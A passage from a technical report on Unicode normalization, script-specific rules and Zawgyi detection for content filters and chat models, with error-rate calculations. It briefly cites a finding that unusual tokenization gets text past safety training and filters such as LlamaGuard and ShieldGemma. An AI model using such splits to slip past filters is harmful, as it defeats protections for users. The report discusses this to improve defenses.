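### Rules for one script or language

Developers can write further rules for the look-alikes that normalization leaves apart. Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues (2022), in *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script*, list six ways to store the Arabic word رئيس ("leader"). Four of them look identical:

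| Sequence | What merges it with the standard spelling |
|---|---|
| U+0631 U+0626 U+064A U+0633 | (standard spelling) |
| U+0631 U+064A U+0654 U+064A U+0633 | NFC |
| U+0631 U+0649 U+0654 U+064A U+0633 | a rule for Arabic |
| U+0631 U+0626 U+06CC U+0633 | a rule for Arabic |

The same team at Google wrote Nisaba, a free library with such rules. *Beyond Arabic* (Gutkin, Johny and colleagues, 2023) describes its version for eleven languages in Arabic script, including Persian, Urdu and Sindhi. Its "visual" rules merge only sequences that look the same, and many of them depend on the letter's position. For example, the Urdu rules turn an Arabic kaf into keheh except at the end of a word, where the two letters look different. A second set, the "reading" rules, changes the appearance of letters to match the language's usual spelling.

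Gutkin and colleagues ran the rules over lists of words from the web, with their frequencies, to see how much text they would change.

| Language | Words changed by visual rules | Words changed by both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sorani Kurdish | 18.27% | 30.07% |
| Sindhi | 17.32% | 21.74% |
| Urdu | 0.09% | 0.10% |

This was an informal check, and the visual rules include NFC, so standard normalization alone would account for part of the change. But the results suggest that a filter for Urdu would gain little from these rules, while a filter for Sorani without them could miss many words on its own list.

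Doctor and colleagues tested whether the rules improve language models and machine translation. For the language models, they trained statistical models on Wikipedia text in eight languages, with and without normalization, and repeated this with 100 random splits of the text. Normalization brought statistically significant improvements in most conditions.

In the language model tests, every sentence that the rules would change stayed in the training set, so the test sentences were identical in both versions. The gain therefore shows that cleaner training text helps a model with text already in the usual form. It doesn't show how much the rules help people whose keyboards produce the variant, who may benefit more.

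The main risk is that the software applies one language's rules to text in another. Nisaba's reading rules turn Arabic yeh (U+064A) into Persian yeh (U+06CC) for Persian, Urdu, Punjabi, Kashmiri and Sorani, but do the opposite for Sindhi and Uyghur. If software mistook a Sindhi post for Urdu, it would insert the letter that the Sindhi rules remove. Posts that mix languages make this more likely. Gutkin and colleagues also had no reliable way to identify some smaller languages while writing the rules, so they warn that some rules may be wrong.

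Even a rule meant for every language can be too broad. The letter waw followed by the vowel mark damma looks like U+06C7, a single letter in Uyghur and some other languages. Doctor and colleagues write that software should merge the two only for languages that use that letter, but both papers list the merger among the rules for all the languages in the library. In a Persian text with its vowels marked, the rule would replace an ordinary letter and its vowel with a letter that Persian doesn't have.

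Normalizers for Indian scripts have similar problems. *Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System for Indic to Indic Languages* (2023) describes the rules of IndicNLP, a library by Anoop Kunchukuttan. Some repeat what NFC already does, such as splitting dotted letters. Another replaces any colon that follows an Indian letter with the visarga, a sign that looks like a colon. This corrects दु:ख ("sorrow") when someone types it with an ordinary colon, but it would also change नाम: राम ("Name: Ram") and misspell the word for "name".

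A rule can also impose one spelling where a language accepts two. For example, a rule in *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* replaces the nasal dot with a consonant. A filter can use such a rule because nobody reads its copy of the text, but a chatbot that changed its users' spelling would probably annoy them.

These libraries cover different languages and have different maintainers. *grapheme-kit* (2026), for example, applies NFC and then its own corrections for Tamil and Sinhala. Unlike Unicode's normalization rules, a library's rules can change between releases. If a developer trains a filter with one release and screens posts with another, the two releases may produce different sequences for the same text.

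For standard Unicode Burmese, a script-specific normalizer would have to put vowel signs, such as the two in ကို, in the prescribed order without moving *asat* where its position matters. Its developers would also have to choose an order for *asat* and the dot below, either the one people type or the one NFC produces. Either order works for a filter if its training data and list of forbidden words use the same one.

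Another approach avoids such rules by drawing the text as an image and giving the model the pixels. Gorman and Pinter suggest this may help with invisible differences, though they warn that any preprocessing before the text is drawn still matters. Two sequences that the font draws alike would reach the model as the same picture. The software would still have to detect Zawgyi text to pick the right font.

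### Detecting and converting legacy text

Conversion works best on a large collection of old text, where errors matter less and the alternative is to discard the data. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) found both Burmese encodings in text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and converted all the Zawgyi to Unicode before training. *Exploring CTC Based End-to-End Techniques for Myanmar Speech Recognition* (2021) did the same with the transcripts of 9,908 audio clips, using Google's detector and the ICU rules. Removing duplicates works better after conversion, because an exact comparison before it would count the same sentence in two encodings as two sentences.

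Some scripts have several legacy encodings, and each needs its own conversion rules. For Chakma, a language of Bangladesh and India, *ChakmaNMT* (2024) collected poems, stories and textbooks in older fonts that store Chakma letters under the codes for Latin characters. Each font assigned the codes differently, so the researchers wrote a program that handled seven fonts. They copied the texts into Word files, which kept the name of the font. A social media post usually doesn't record its font, so a platform would have to work it out from the text.

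Screening new messages is harder because the detector's mistakes affect people who are writing now. Suppose 10,000 messages in Burmese script arrive, and 200 of them (2 percent) are in Zawgyi. The detector catches 98 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The service then converts 196 Zawgyi messages correctly but also turns 98 Unicode messages into nonsense, so a third of the 294 converted messages are damaged.

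The next table repeats the calculation with the same detector and different shares of Zawgyi.

| Share in Zawgyi | Zawgyi messages | Converted correctly | Missed | Unicode messages damaged | Damaged share of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 90 | 8% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 4 | 98 | 33% |
| 1% | 100 | 98 | 2 | 99 | 50% |

If a filter can read only Unicode and 50 percent of 10,000 messages are in Zawgyi, conversion cuts the number it can't read from 5,000 to 150. At 2 percent Zawgyi, the number falls from 200 to 102. At 1 percent, it rises from 100 to 101, so the service would do slightly better without conversion.

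The detector is equally accurate in every row. As Zawgyi use declines, conversion helps less because there are fewer messages to repair, while more Unicode messages are at risk of being wrongly converted. Conversion also changes whom the filter fails, from people who write in Zawgyi to mostly people who write correct Unicode.

A service can require more certainty before it converts a message. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 90 percent of Zawgyi messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. If 2 percent of 10,000 messages are in Zawgyi, the service misses 20 and damages about 10, which leaves 30 that the filter can't read, compared with 102 under the looser threshold. If 50 percent are in Zawgyi, the stricter threshold leaves 505 unreadable, compared with 150. The service therefore needs to adjust the threshold regularly while a country changes encodings.

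The overall error rate can also hide a much higher error rate for one language. In the example with 2 percent Zawgyi, suppose 9,600 of the 9,800 Unicode messages are in Burmese and 200 are in Shan. If the detector wrongly flags 48 Burmese messages and 50 Shan ones, its error rate on Unicode messages is still 1 percent, but its errors damage 0.5 percent of the Burmese messages and 25 percent of the Shan ones.

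Converting Zawgyi to Unicode doesn't help Shan writers, because Zawgyi can't represent their language properly and their correct messages are already in Unicode. The Unicode Consortium warns that hand-written detection rules are especially prone to mistaking such messages for Zawgyi. A platform that uses Google's statistical detector would still need to measure its errors separately for each language.

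Carr and colleagues proposed searching for both versions of an ambiguous query, and a filter could similarly screen both the original and the converted text and act if it flagged either one. A wrong guess about the encoding would no longer hide a threat, because one of the versions would be readable. Screening would take up to twice as much computation, and garbled text might sometimes resemble an insult and cause a false alarm. Software that displays the text would still have to choose one version to show readers.

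### Training on both variants

Training on both variants lets a filter learn to read them directly, so it doesn't have to guess the encoding or risk damaging the text. The filter could also use the rest of a post to interpret an ambiguous word, or read a post that contains both encodings.

The extra examples can require little new labelling, because a label that applies to one variant applies to the others. A developer can run labelled Vietnamese posts through NFD to get a decomposed copy of each. Nkemelu and colleagues could have kept the Zawgyi original of each post they converted to Unicode, which would have given them a second set of labelled examples in the sequences people typed. The copies add training time, though, and chat model developers would also need them in safety training.

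Another method is to split the same training text into tokens in different ways, so that the model becomes familiar with more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest investigating BPE dropout and subword regularization, which both do this. They also cite Geh and colleagues, who found in 2025 that splitting a text into unusual tokens can get it past safety training and the filters LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. That is a reason to include such splits in safety training, but the finding concerns attacks and doesn't show that the training would work.

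There is little direct evidence on whether training on both variants helps. Facebook AI, Nkemelu and colleagues, and the speech recognition researchers all converted Zawgyi before training, so their results don't show whether a system trained on both encodings would have done better. Other teams may have made the comparison.

The closest result comes from Gorman and Pinter, whose Hindi parser scored only 0.29 points lower when trained on mixed spellings than after normalization. Training on both spellings may therefore work nearly as well as merging them, at least when both are common enough. Zawgyi and Unicode differ much more than the Hindi spellings do, so a filter would probably need many more examples to learn both.

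### The same text for the filter and the model

A service that rewrites text can give the new version only to the filter or to everyone. Giving it only to the filter suits NFKC and Nisaba's reading rules, which change how the text looks, because the chat model and other readers still get exactly what the writer typed.

The drawback is that errors stay hidden. If the detector mistakes a Unicode threat for Zawgyi, conversion garbles the text the filter checks, but the victim still receives the original threat. Even if the conversion is correct, a chat model that receives the original Zawgyi may refuse harmful requests less reliably than it would in Unicode.

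If everyone gets the converted text, conversion mistakes affect both the filter and the readers. A garbled threat is then unreadable to the victim too, and a garbled request to a chatbot probably gets a useless answer. The writer can also notice the damage and complain. The Unicode Consortium recommends that websites detect the encoding, convert the text to Unicode and display the result so that readers can read every message, but it doesn't discuss filters.

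Converting the messages themselves, and not only the filter's copy, would harm innocent writers. In the example with 2 percent Zawgyi, 98 correct messages would become gibberish for everyone. People with Zawgyi phones would also need the text converted back to read it, which Facebook's system did.

For NFC, giving the filter and the model the same normalized text is the better default, since the change is invisible and requires no detector that could make mistakes. The exception is work that depends on exact code points, such as the programmer's file name. For Zawgyi, a chatbot could avoid most of the guessing by asking users which encoding they use. The Unicode Consortium describes a similar option for websites, a prominent control for choosing the encoding. The chatbot could then convert each message to Unicode for both the filter and the model, and convert the answer back for the user's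 phone. But many people don't know which encoding their phone uses, so the control would need to show a sample word in both encodings and let users pick the one that looks right.
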